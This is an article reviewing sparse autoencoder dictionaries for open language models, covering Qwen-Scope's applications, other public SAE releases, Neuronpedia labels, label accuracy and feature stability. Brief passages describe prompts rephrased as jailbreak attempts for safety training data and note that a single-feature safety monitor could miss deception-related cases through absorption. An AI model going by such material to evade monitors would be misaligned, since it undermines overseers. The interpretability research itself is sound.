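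*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* fills part of this gap by testing six of the SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layers 7, 18 and 30, the SAEs with k = 50 left 24%, 33% and 28% of the variance unexplained, and those with k = 100 left 21%, 28% and 24%. Across all six, the FVE ranged from about 0.67 to 0.79.

These figures leave out the 0.8% of tokens with extremely large activations. With those tokens included, both SAEs at layer 7 did slightly worse than guessing the mean activation. The Qwen team had removed such activations from the training data to keep training stable, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. They are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text. They are so large that they dominate any average. At layer 18, including them makes the k = 50 SAE look better, with 23% unexplained instead of 33%, although it reconstructs the ordinary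 tokens no better.

Users should therefore leave these tokens out, but the release doesn't give the cut-off the team used. The researchers who ran the independent test tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median activation length. The choice made no difference at layers 7 and 18, but at layer 30 the highest cut-off removed no tokens. Using reconstructions at every position could also damage the model. The same researchers trained their own top-k SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B without the outliers. When they used the reconstructions for all tokens, the model's loss was 2.87, compared with 2.50 for SAEs trained on all tokens.

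A second problem is that six of the seven models have SAEs only for the pretrained version, while most people use the chat version. According to Qwen's model cards, applying the SAEs to the chat version is reasonable in most situations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, using 549 items from its study of refusals and wrong answers. On average, the SAE explained only half of the variance in the chat model's activations, and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same direction. The paper calls the transfer marginal. But intervening on the study's selected features flipped the result in 30 out of 30 cases, so individual features can be useful even where the overall reconstruction is poor.

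An earlier check in the same study gave better figures, 0.82 and 0.90, but it read the wrong layer. The mistake is easy to make because the SAE expects the raw residual stream after the last layer, whereas a common software library stores the final state after normalisation.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the transfer problem by training SAEs directly on Qwen3 chat models, with public text.

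### Steering away from unwanted Chinese

The first application is steering, here with h for the residual stream and d for the feature's direction:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α suppresses it. One can find a suitable feature by collecting texts with and without some property and looking for the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets, or by searching automatically written labels.

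In the paper's first example, a Qwen3 model was prompted in English but switched to Chinese partway through its answer. Deng and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly they fired on that answer and found a highly active one, feature 6159, that responds to Chinese. When they suppressed it, the model stayed in English. In the second example, they activated feature 36398 while the model was continuing a story in modern Chinese, and the model changed to a classical literary style.

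Both are single examples, and the paper gives no success rate for either. A line in the prompt asking for English, or for classical Chinese, might have worked just as well. Another simple alternative that doesn't require an SAE is a steering vector made by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on Chinese text. The paper doesn't compare its examples with either method.

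The paper's later work on fine-tuning provides better evidence. The researchers took responses in which the model had switched to Chinese without being asked, went back to the token just before the switch, and subtracted the Chinese feature's direction at the last layer. The model then switched less often, and larger subtractions reduced switching further. Subtracting a feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't come only from disturbing the model. In all five models they examined, the Chinese feature's value also rose over the tokens before the switch.

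### Comparing benchmarks by their features

Developers test each new version of a model on a range of benchmarks, and many of the questions are near-repeats. The paper's example is a pair of maths problems that ask what percentage of someone's spools of thread are blue and what percentage of someone's socks are red, and a model that can solve one can almost certainly solve the other.

The direct way to measure a benchmark's redundancy is to find how few of its questions are needed to rank a group of models in the same order as the full benchmark. Deng and colleagues did this with 26 checkpoints from pretraining runs. They ranked the checkpoints on random subsets of every size and compared each ranking with the full benchmark's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the order is identical. They then averaged the results over all sizes.

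This requires running every model on every question, so they also tried a score that needs only the features active on the last token of each question. If F is the number of distinct features that the whole benchmark activates, and c_n is the average share of them that n random questions activate, then for a benchmark of N questions

feature redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / F

In a benchmark of three questions that activate features {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, each question activates two of the three features, so c_1 is 0.67. Two questions together activate 0.89 of the features on average, and all three together activate all of them. The sum of these values is 2.56, and dividing it by F = 3 gives 0.85. If the three questions each activated two features that the others did not, the values would be 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and dividing their sum by F = 6 would give 0.33.

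Across 17 benchmarks, the feature-based redundancy score had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the score based on model rankings. This is impressive for a method that doesn't need any model answers, but some of the agreement may come from benchmark size. If two benchmarks both need 200 questions to rank the models reliably, the one with 10,000 questions will count as more redundant than the one with 500. The feature-based score also tends to rise with size, because each additional question tends to add fewer new features. Size can't explain all of the agreement, since GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, scored as more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000. But it is hard to say how much the SAE adds without knowing how well size alone, or a standard measure of similarity in the questions' wording, correlates with the ranking-based score.

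The 0.85 figure applies to redundancy within a benchmark, and the evidence on overlap between benchmarks is weaker. The researchers took 28 pairs from eight benchmarks and compared the overlap in each pair's features with how closely models' scores on the two benchmarks rose and fell together. The correlation was 0.68. Better models tend to do better on everything, which makes even unrelated benchmarks look similar. After the researchers controlled for this using scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the correlation rose to 0.76.

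The Qwen-Scope paper reports that 63% of the features GSM8K activates also appear in MATH, a harder set of problems, but only 10% of MATH's features appear in GSM8K. It concludes that a benchmark suite that includes MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That seems premature, because more than a third of GSM8K's features are missing from MATH and the paper doesn't test how dropping it would affect model rankings.

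### Classifying toxic text

For the third application, the researchers used a collection of toxic and clean texts in 13 languages. They set aside 4,000 labelled texts per language to find the features and 1,000 to test them, half toxic in each case. In every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, they calculated for each feature

Δ = share of toxic texts on which it fires − share of clean texts on which it fires

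and picked between one and ten features with the highest Δ. If any of them fires anywhere in a new text, the classifier calls the text toxic.

On English, the best layer in each model reached an F1 above 0.90. F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Since half of the test texts were toxic, labeling every text toxic would score 0.67. The researchers chose the best layer using the test results, which makes the reported F1 somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because choosing the layer with the highest single Δ in the first 4,000 texts usually led to the same layer or one nearly as good.

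The figure above 0.90 doesn't apply to the other languages. Features chosen on English texts worked well for Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and worst for Amharic. Combining a few layers helped with some of the harder languages.

The method requires labelled examples, although Alibaba Cloud advertises that it needs no additional training. The same examples could be used to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. The paper doesn't compare the method with a probe or with prompting the model to judge whether a text is toxic. Even a comparison with a list of swear words would have shown whether the features detect more than vocabulary. With a tenth of the labelled texts, the method reached about 99% of its full performance, but a probe might also need very few.

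Regardless of its accuracy, the method has the advantage that one can trace each decision to a particular feature on a particular token. A probe combines thousands of numbers, so its mistakes are harder to investigate.

### Writing safety training data

The researchers also used features to decide what new training data to write. A judge model selected safety-relevant features in layer 30 of Qwen3-8B based on their labels, and the researchers checked which of these never fired on an existing set of safety examples. For each missing feature, GPT-4 wrote a matching request and rephrased it as a jailbreak attempt. The researchers kept only the prompts that activated the feature.

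The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features, which was nearly guaranteed because the researchers discarded prompts that missed their target. A better test is whether the data improves the model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different safety data, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

| Safety data | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Accuracy |
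|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 synthetic, no target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 synthetic, with target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The second row is a good baseline because it also uses synthetic safety data and differs only in how the researchers chose what to write. Aiming at missing features raised accuracy by nearly six points. Alibaba Cloud's claim that the method makes training data about 15 times more efficient presumably comes from comparing the third row with the last, since 120,000 is 15 times 8,000.

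The whole gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. It complied with slightly more harmful requests than it did after training on either of the other 8,000-example mixtures. In this test, the method mainly made the model less overcautious, although the researchers proposed it as a way to teach refusal in rare dangerous situations.

### A feature-based term in fine-tuning

Steering has to continue for as long as the model is in use. To make the change permanent, Deng and colleagues built the suppression of language features into fine-tuning, using a method called SASFT. They first find features that fire much more strongly on one language than on all the others. During fine-tuning, they add a second term to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

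loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ ReLU(f(x) − α)

Here f(x) is the value of a selected feature, such as a Chinese feature, on a token of non-Chinese training text, before the SAE sets small values to zero. The constant α is that feature's normal average for the language of the text, and the sum runs over the selected features. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if α is 1, a value of 3 adds 2 to the penalty and a value of 0.5 adds nothing. The penalty is zero when every selected Chinese feature is at or below its normal average, and it does not apply to Chinese text.

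The researchers compared this method with alternatives, which they did not do in the steering examples. The alternatives were ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning followed by GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and a version they label "SFT+Penalty". The table gives the share of responses that switched into the wrong language after training on 210,000 examples.

| Model and language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best alternative | With the feature term |
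|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The method reduced language switching by 26% to 100% across 12 comparisons, including a second set of runs with 110,000 examples. The reduction exceeded 50% in 10 of them, although the results are commonly summarized as a cut of about half. The two exceptions, 31% and 26%, were both for Qwen3-8B switching to Chinese. This is the most common error in Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models, and the alternatives reduced it almost as much.

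The paper's claim that the method consistently beats the baselines is also slightly too strong. With 110,000 examples, GRPO reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of switching to Russian to 0.06%, while the feature term reduced it to 0.07%. Several of the percentage reductions listed for GRPO on this model don't match the rates beside them, so the comparison with GRPO is less reliable than the others.

Switching affected fewer than one response in 100 to begin with, so side effects matter. Results on general benchmarks were mixed. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 2 points on MMLU and 3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, but raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, by 2.4. The paper doesn't compare the method with blocking Chinese characters whenever an answer should be in English, which would be crude but wouldn't require retraining the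 model.

### Making a rare failure more common in reinforcement learning

The last application deals with endless repetition, where a model keeps repeating the same passage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Training can do little to correct a failure that almost never occurs in these answers.

To find repetition features, the researchers compared the first and last occurrence of the same token in a looping answer and looked for the features whose activation had increased the most. Amplifying these features made Qwen3-8B repeat itself, and suppressing them reduced repetition. But the same features also activated when the model had good reason to repeat something, such as a question the user had asked it to copy. A penalty like the one for language switching could therefore have damaged the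 model's ability to repeat text when it needed to.

Instead, the team amplified the features in one answer from each group, so that training regularly included a bad example to move away from. In Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts fell much faster and further than it did under the same reinforcement learning without the added example. Scores on MGSM, a multilingual maths benchmark, rose by 5.6, 2.3 and 5.8 points from before training, while instruction-following scores fell slightly in all three models.

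The team first tried to use steering to produce better answers. That failed because steering couldn't make the model reason correctly through several steps, and it sometimes made the text less fluent. The team then used steering to produce bad examples for the model to avoid, where fluency doesn't matter. But repetitive examples like these are also easy to make without an SAE, by copying a sentence from a normal answer many times, and the paper includes no test of whether that would have worked as well.

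## Other open dictionaries, and how their features are labelled and browsed

Google and Alibaba trained SAEs for their own models. The public dictionaries for Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss mostly come from outside those companies. Many cover only one layer, and they have little documentation.

The broadest set is Llama Scope, made by OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. Its 256 SAEs cover every layer and sublayer of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's *llama3.1-8b* page also lists a dictionary that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made for that model's MLPs. OpenMOSS later trained SAEs for a Llama model that DeepSeek had adapted to reason like R1, and these appear on Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* page.

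The company Goodfire trained two SAEs on R1 itself, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, and announced them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and few independent researchers can run a model of that size, so the download, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, includes databases of the texts that activate each feature most.

Goodfire also published SAEs for two Llama chat models, after removing features it considered harmful. Most of these related to graphic descriptions of crime. The harmful features, together with dead features, made up about 30% of the 8B model's dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B model's. The published dictionaries are therefore poorly suited to studying how Llama represents harmful content, though Goodfire invites safety researchers to request the features it removed from the 70B dictionary.

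Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page lists SAEs for that model by the researcher Andy Arditi. They use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Arditi and a collaborator named Chen also trained SAEs to reproduce work on "misaligned persona" features in smaller models, and Neuronpedia added those SAEs in the same period.

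None of the dictionaries in this table comes from the model's developer.

| Model | Trained by | Layers and site | Dictionary | Licence or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | OpenMOSS | All layers and sublayers | 32,000 or 128,000 features; top-k in training | Listed as July 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | EleutherAI | MLP, including layer 23 | 262,000 features; a top-k variant | Listed as July 2024 |
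| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OpenMOSS | Residual stream, including layer 15 | 32,000 features | February 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Goodfire | Layer 19 | L0 of 91 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chat | Goodfire | Residual stream, layer 50 | L0 of 121 | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| DeepSeek R1 | Goodfire | Layer 37 | Two SAEs | No licence stated |
| gpt-oss-20b | Andy Arditi | Residual stream, including layer 11 | 131,000 features; BatchTopK | September 2025 |
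| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Arditi and Chen | Layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27 | One SAE per listed layer | On Neuronpedia by late 2025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Community developer | All 64 layers | 40,960 features; top-k, k = 50 | No licence stated |

### A dictionary for code

The dictionary in the last row, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, is meant only to support the training of a draft model, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead so that the large model can check the guesses together. The large model writes faster when it accepts more of the guesses. To find the features that matter most for this when Qwen3.8-27B writes code, the developer trained each SAE on 110 million tokens from coding data, partly written by Qwen3.8-27B itself.

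Masking the 1,000 features ranked highest for code reduced the draft model's acceptance by 18.3%, while masking random features had almost no effect. The SAEs left between 6% and 23% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. This is mostly lower than the 21% to 33% measured for Qwen-Scope on Qwen3-8B, but the two ranges are hard to compare because code is a much narrower kind of text and the models differ.

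Specialising made the SAEs worse at handling the model's thinking text, so the developer also published them as they stood after 50 million tokens. On the suite's own measure, the reconstruction penalty on thinking text was 8.5% with these earlier versions and 16% with the final ones. The earlier set, or a dictionary trained on mixed text, would be better for studying how Qwen3.8 reasons in general.

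### Loading the weights and browsing the features

These releases come in different file formats, and the SAELens library handles most of the differences. The user names a release and one SAE in it, and the library downloads the weights. It can then run the SAE on activations from any model in PyTorch, the most common framework for this research. SAELens can also train new SAEs.

The SAEs accept any vector of the right length, so the software won't detect when a user supplies activations from the wrong layer, as happened in the study of Qwen3-1.7B. Users also need to check the names. The sample code that McDougall and colleagues give for Gemma 3 4B specifies an SAE from layer 12 in a folder that covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

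Visitors can use Neuronpedia without writing code. They can search for features whose labels are close in meaning to a query, or enter text to see which features activate on it. They can also steer many of the models, choosing how strongly to apply a feature and how random the output should be. Programs can use the same functions through an API, which the site has offered since March 2024.

Neuronpedia's tools vary by model. For the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, it offers both types of search and can generate attribution graphs. For Gemma 2 2B, users can draw the graph for a prompt with either single-layer or cross-layer transcoders and compare the two. Each graph includes scores for how completely its features, rather than error terms, account for the output.

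### Reading one feature page

Each feature has its own page, described in Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. The page shows the passages on which the feature fired most strongly, a short label based on them, the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and how often it fires. Visitors can enter their own text to see the feature's value on every token, and they can vote on a label or write a better one. Some labels have a score of up to 100, but many have none.

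Neuronpedia labels one feature "documentation links and related topics". The feature has a density of 0.006%, meaning it activates on six of every 100,000 tokens. It most strongly promotes the tokens "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and most strongly suppresses "official", "documentation" and their equivalents in Spanish, French and Chinese.

These two lists are computed from the feature's direction, without running the model on any text. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. EleutherAI explains that multiplying the feature's direction by the same matrix gives the feature's own contribution to those scores. If the direction were (1, 2) and the row for "Introduction" were (0.3, 0.2), the feature would contribute 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 to that token's score. The calculation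 ignores all the layers between the feature and the output, so it is less informative for features in early layers.

The lists add information that the label leaves out. A feature that suppresses "official documentation" and promotes "Introduction" probably acts just after the model has written "official documentation", when it is about to name the sections of a manual. The feature seems to have more to do with this position in the text than with the subject given in the label. One could check this by entering a list of manual sections in the test box, then a sentence that mentions documentation in passing.

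### Labels that fit a few examples

According to Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the labelling method behind many of these pages gives a language model only the 24 tokens around each peak activation, the token at the peak, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The method leaves out weaker activations, so its labels tend to be too narrow.

Feature 45033 in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B shows how narrow a label can be. Neuronpedia labels it "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" (an English brand, a German word for teeth, a type of bicycle and the French for trees). The feature's density is 0.158%. If that holds for the page's sample of 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens, the feature fired about 2,000 times, though its label lists only four words. All four have a "b" soon after the start, and the promoted tokens include "bery" and "bers", so the feature may have to do with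 spelling. A visitor could test this with words such as "urban" and "ebony".

In another case, the labelling model seems to have mistaken a spelling pattern for a meaning. Neuronpedia labels a Gemma 3 27B transcoder feature "opinions and descriptions", and both nouns end in "-ions". The feature's largest effect by far is to suppress the word endings "-ions" and "-ion". It suppresses "-ions" by 1.79 and boosts no token by more than 0.39.

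A second labelling model may give a completely different answer. For feature 27864 at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia has three labels:

- "proper nouns and named entities across multiple languages and domains" (Claude Haiku 4.5)
- "technical and procedural descriptions related to network communication" (GPT-4o mini)
- "Slavic patronymics like 'ovich'" (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite)

The third label could be a special case of the first, but the second is about something else. Gemini also used a different labelling method from the other two, so the disagreement doesn't come only from the choice of model. The feature fires on fewer than about 600 of the roughly 122 million tokens in the sample (its density rounds to 0.000%), and no token gets a boost above 0.11, so there may be no pattern to find.

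A labelling model has to produce some output even then. In one entry on Neuronpedia's list of recent labels, Gemini's unfinished reasoning appears in place of the label. The ten peak tokens Gemini received included "Lookout", "something", "time", "DIAG" and four copies of "locked". One candidate explanation in the reasoning was that the feature detects particular words followed by what one would expect after them, which is true of almost any text. The entry broke off before Gemini produced a better one.

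Other labels on the same list fit well, such as "browser developer tools" beside a passage about the React DevTools Profiler. The label "study what" does not fit the text beside it, which is the name of a restaurant in Modena. All of these features are among the last few hundred in a dictionary of 262,000. Matryoshka training puts the broader features first, so this end of the dictionary is probably worse than average.

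### How many labels are right

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, randomly sampled 200 features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B (layer 31, 262,000 features, medium L0) and read the strongest examples and the Neuronpedia label for each. For 155 features, the examples had no clear pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label and 22 an inaccurate one. So 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. Given the sample size, the share for the whole dictionary could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%.

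This may be too pessimistic about the features people use. Features early in the dictionary had good labels more often and tend to fire more often. A feature whose examples look unrelated may still have a consistent effect on the output, like the one about reputation that Paulo and colleagues found. Meng and colleagues also had a reason to look for faults, since they were proposing another way to write labels. But even among features with a clear pattern, about half the labels were wrong.

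This matters for studies that use labels to decide which features to examine. Vetter and colleagues chose which features to steer partly by their labels, and they appear to have used the same dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. Their steering results don't depend on the labels being right, but misleading labels could have led them to miss features that matter just as much.

A label that is too broad can be hard to notice because it still fits the examples. Meng and colleagues cite *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, a 2025 paper by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, for this problem. Falsifying a label means looking for passages that match it but leave the feature inactive. Random passages give little help in choosing between "documentation links" and the narrower "start of a list of manual sections", because almost none of them mention documentation and either label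 would predict an inactive feature. A passage with a documentation link but no list of sections would distinguish the two. If the feature stayed inactive on it, a researcher would narrow the label and test it again. *SAGE* (2026), by Han, Xu and colleagues, automates this kind of cycle with language-model agents that propose a label, test it and refine it.

### Naming a feature from its direction

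Meng and colleagues propose SAEVerbalizer, a method that adds a feature's direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to name the feature. It writes labels without using example texts. Activation oracles work in a similar way, but their input is an activation from a particular text instead of a dictionary entry.

The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, the method changes the activations of the prompt's last four tokens:

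h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here h is a token's activation, v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the four activations, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. If the activations had an average length of 100, the method would add a vector of length 20. The later layers then process the changed activations, and the model writes up to 15 tokens. Training adjusts only the layers after the injection, because changing earlier layers would alter the space in which the SAE's directions are meaningful.

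Meng and colleagues took their training labels from Neuronpedia and filtered out the bad ones. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated whether each feature's examples shared a clear pattern, whether the label was specific, and how many of the examples the label matched. The researchers trained the verbalizer on up to 48,000 of the features that passed and tested it on others it had not seen. The judge decided whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's.

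Without training, Gemma 3 27B's output matched the Neuronpedia label for less than 3% of features. With 48,000 training examples at layer 16, it matched for 52% of features in the standard test set, 56% in a set with a stricter filter, and 80.5% in a strict set drawn from the start of the dictionary. With 1,500 training examples, the figures were 36%, 41% and 74%, respectively. The next table shows the results by layer with 12,000 training examples.

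| Layer of Gemma 3 27B | Layers left after it | Standard filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, early features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 31 | 30 | 39.4% | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| 40 | 21 | 40.3% | 37.1% | 55.5% |
| 53 | 8 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

The verbalizer did worst at layer 53, where only eight layers remain to turn the direction into words. But each layer has a different dictionary, and some dictionaries may have features that are harder to name. Smaller models did much worse, and Gemma 3 1B never scored above 20% in the standard test.

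These figures measure agreement with the usual labels, so they don't show whether the verbalizer's labels are better. If a verbalizer wrote a correct label where Neuronpedia's was wrong, it would lose a point. The judge was also lenient, accepting labels that were broader or narrower than the reference, or just closely associated with it. All the scored features had passed the filter, so the test leaves out the features that most need new labels, which made up nearly nine-tenths of the random sample.

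A few selected cases suggest that the method could add more literal descriptions. One feature's strongest activation is always on the word "forever". Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer's description is "forever". For a feature that always peaks on "lively", the verbalizer's "lively atmosphere" is closer than Neuronpedia's "energetic social activities and atmospheres".

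A trained verbalizer's clearer advantage is that it can label a new SAE's features from their directions alone, while the usual method has to gather example texts for every feature. Meng and colleagues applied their verbalizer without further training to a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with 65,000 features, and it agreed with the existing labels on 64% of the standard test set. The verbalizer can also label another model's features after an adapter, a single matrix trained on ordinary text, translates their directions. With directions from Gemma 3 1B, this did about as well as a verbalizer trained for that model (18.2% against 17.6%), but with directions from the 4B model it did somewhat worse (32.8% against 37.6%).

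Meng and colleagues also tried inputs that don't correspond to any single feature. When they added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and for coffee, the verbalizer wrote "love of coffee", so it can combine two meanings instead of just recalling a stored label. When they reversed the direction for "lessons learned", it wrote "lesson plan". They take such cases to suggest that the verbalizer tracks how meaning changes when a direction is reversed. But feature values in Gemma Scope 2 are never negative, so a reversed direction has no agreed meaning to check the output against. The verbalizer's output was also just as fluent for these directions as for real features.

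## Tests of whether dictionary features are real and useful

A feature can have an accurate label and still result from chance in the SAE's training. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find the features a language model uses. If they do, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find much the same features, and those features should outperform random directions in practical tests. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

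### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

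Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label got a detection score of 0.865. The most similar feature in the second SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 and seems to respond to fragments of words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a good label doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature.

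The result depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older L1 penalty, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 than with the top-k rule that Qwen-Scope uses. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and rose with longer training.

According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Some of the similarity between features in neighbouring layers of that suite may therefore come from the shared seed.

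Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up activations and should not be treated as a complete list of the model's features. Someone who monitors a model with one tested feature can keep using the same SAE, so the seed makes little difference. But a researcher who finds no deception feature in a dictionary has learned little, because training with another seed might have produced one.

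### Splitting and absorption

The width of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of feature splitting in a Gemma Scope SAE, which has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This does little harm, since a user who wants all words beginning with L can combine the two.

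Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 fires on tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. But it stays inactive on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. The examples for feature 1085 are all variants of the word "short", so nothing in them suggests a connection to spelling.

To find out where the spelling information had gone, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise words starting with "s". Feature 1085 was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as feature 6510. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it added roughly as much of that direction to the residual stream as feature 6510 normally would. Removing feature 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first took the probe's direction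 out of feature 1085, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

They reproduced absorption with four invented features whose true directions they knew. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE learned to switch the first off whenever the second was present. Absorption can therefore arise from the sparsity penalty alone, even if the model's own features are perfectly separate.

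The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly takes over. A safety monitor based on a single feature could miss cases for this reason, and the feature's page wouldn't reveal them because it shows only passages on which the feature fires.

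Wide dictionaries can also merge concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the feature directions of another. The new SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The model may well represent these parts separately, as with the "French contract" feature.

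A narrow dictionary leaves information out. Leask and colleagues took features from a larger SAE for GPT-2 and added them to a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error because they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased it because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, so the reconstruction included it twice. When the width doubles, only about a third of the larger SAE's features contain information that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

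### What Matryoshka training changes

Gemma Scope 2 uses nested dictionaries to reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method for SAEs. The main part of its loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group of features, x̂₂ the one from the next larger group, and x̂ₙ the one from the whole dictionary.

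Their example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. The nested loss is meant to prevent this in the same way as with the French contracts.

In a test with invented features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with very little overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE also had much less absorption, but it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately.

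The incentive for absorption remains inside each group. If "starts with S" and "short" both belong to the smallest group, the SAE can still use one fewer active feature by merging them. Nesting also doesn't solve the problem with seeds. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it doesn't guarantee that the same valuable features return in another training run or at another sparsity level.

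### Probing and steering compared with simpler methods

A feature can be useful even if it isn't one the model itself uses. For a concept that people can already name, the obvious alternative is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues compared the two in their spelling test. For each letter, they took the SAE feature closest to the probe and measured how well it detected words starting with that letter. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and none performed as well as the probe. Features in very sparse SAEs missed many words, while those in less sparse SAEs fired on too many wrong ones.

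The probe has an advantage because it was trained on exactly this task. But a user who wants to detect a known concept usually needs labelled examples anyway, if only to find the right feature and check that it works. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues studied probing more broadly. Chanin cites their paper in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) as one of those that cast doubt on SAEs by comparing them with supervised methods.

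The evidence on steering with SAEs is mixed. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for SAE interpretability, cites papers on both sides. One is AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, whose title includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Arad, Mueller and Belinkov counter in their paper's title that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features".

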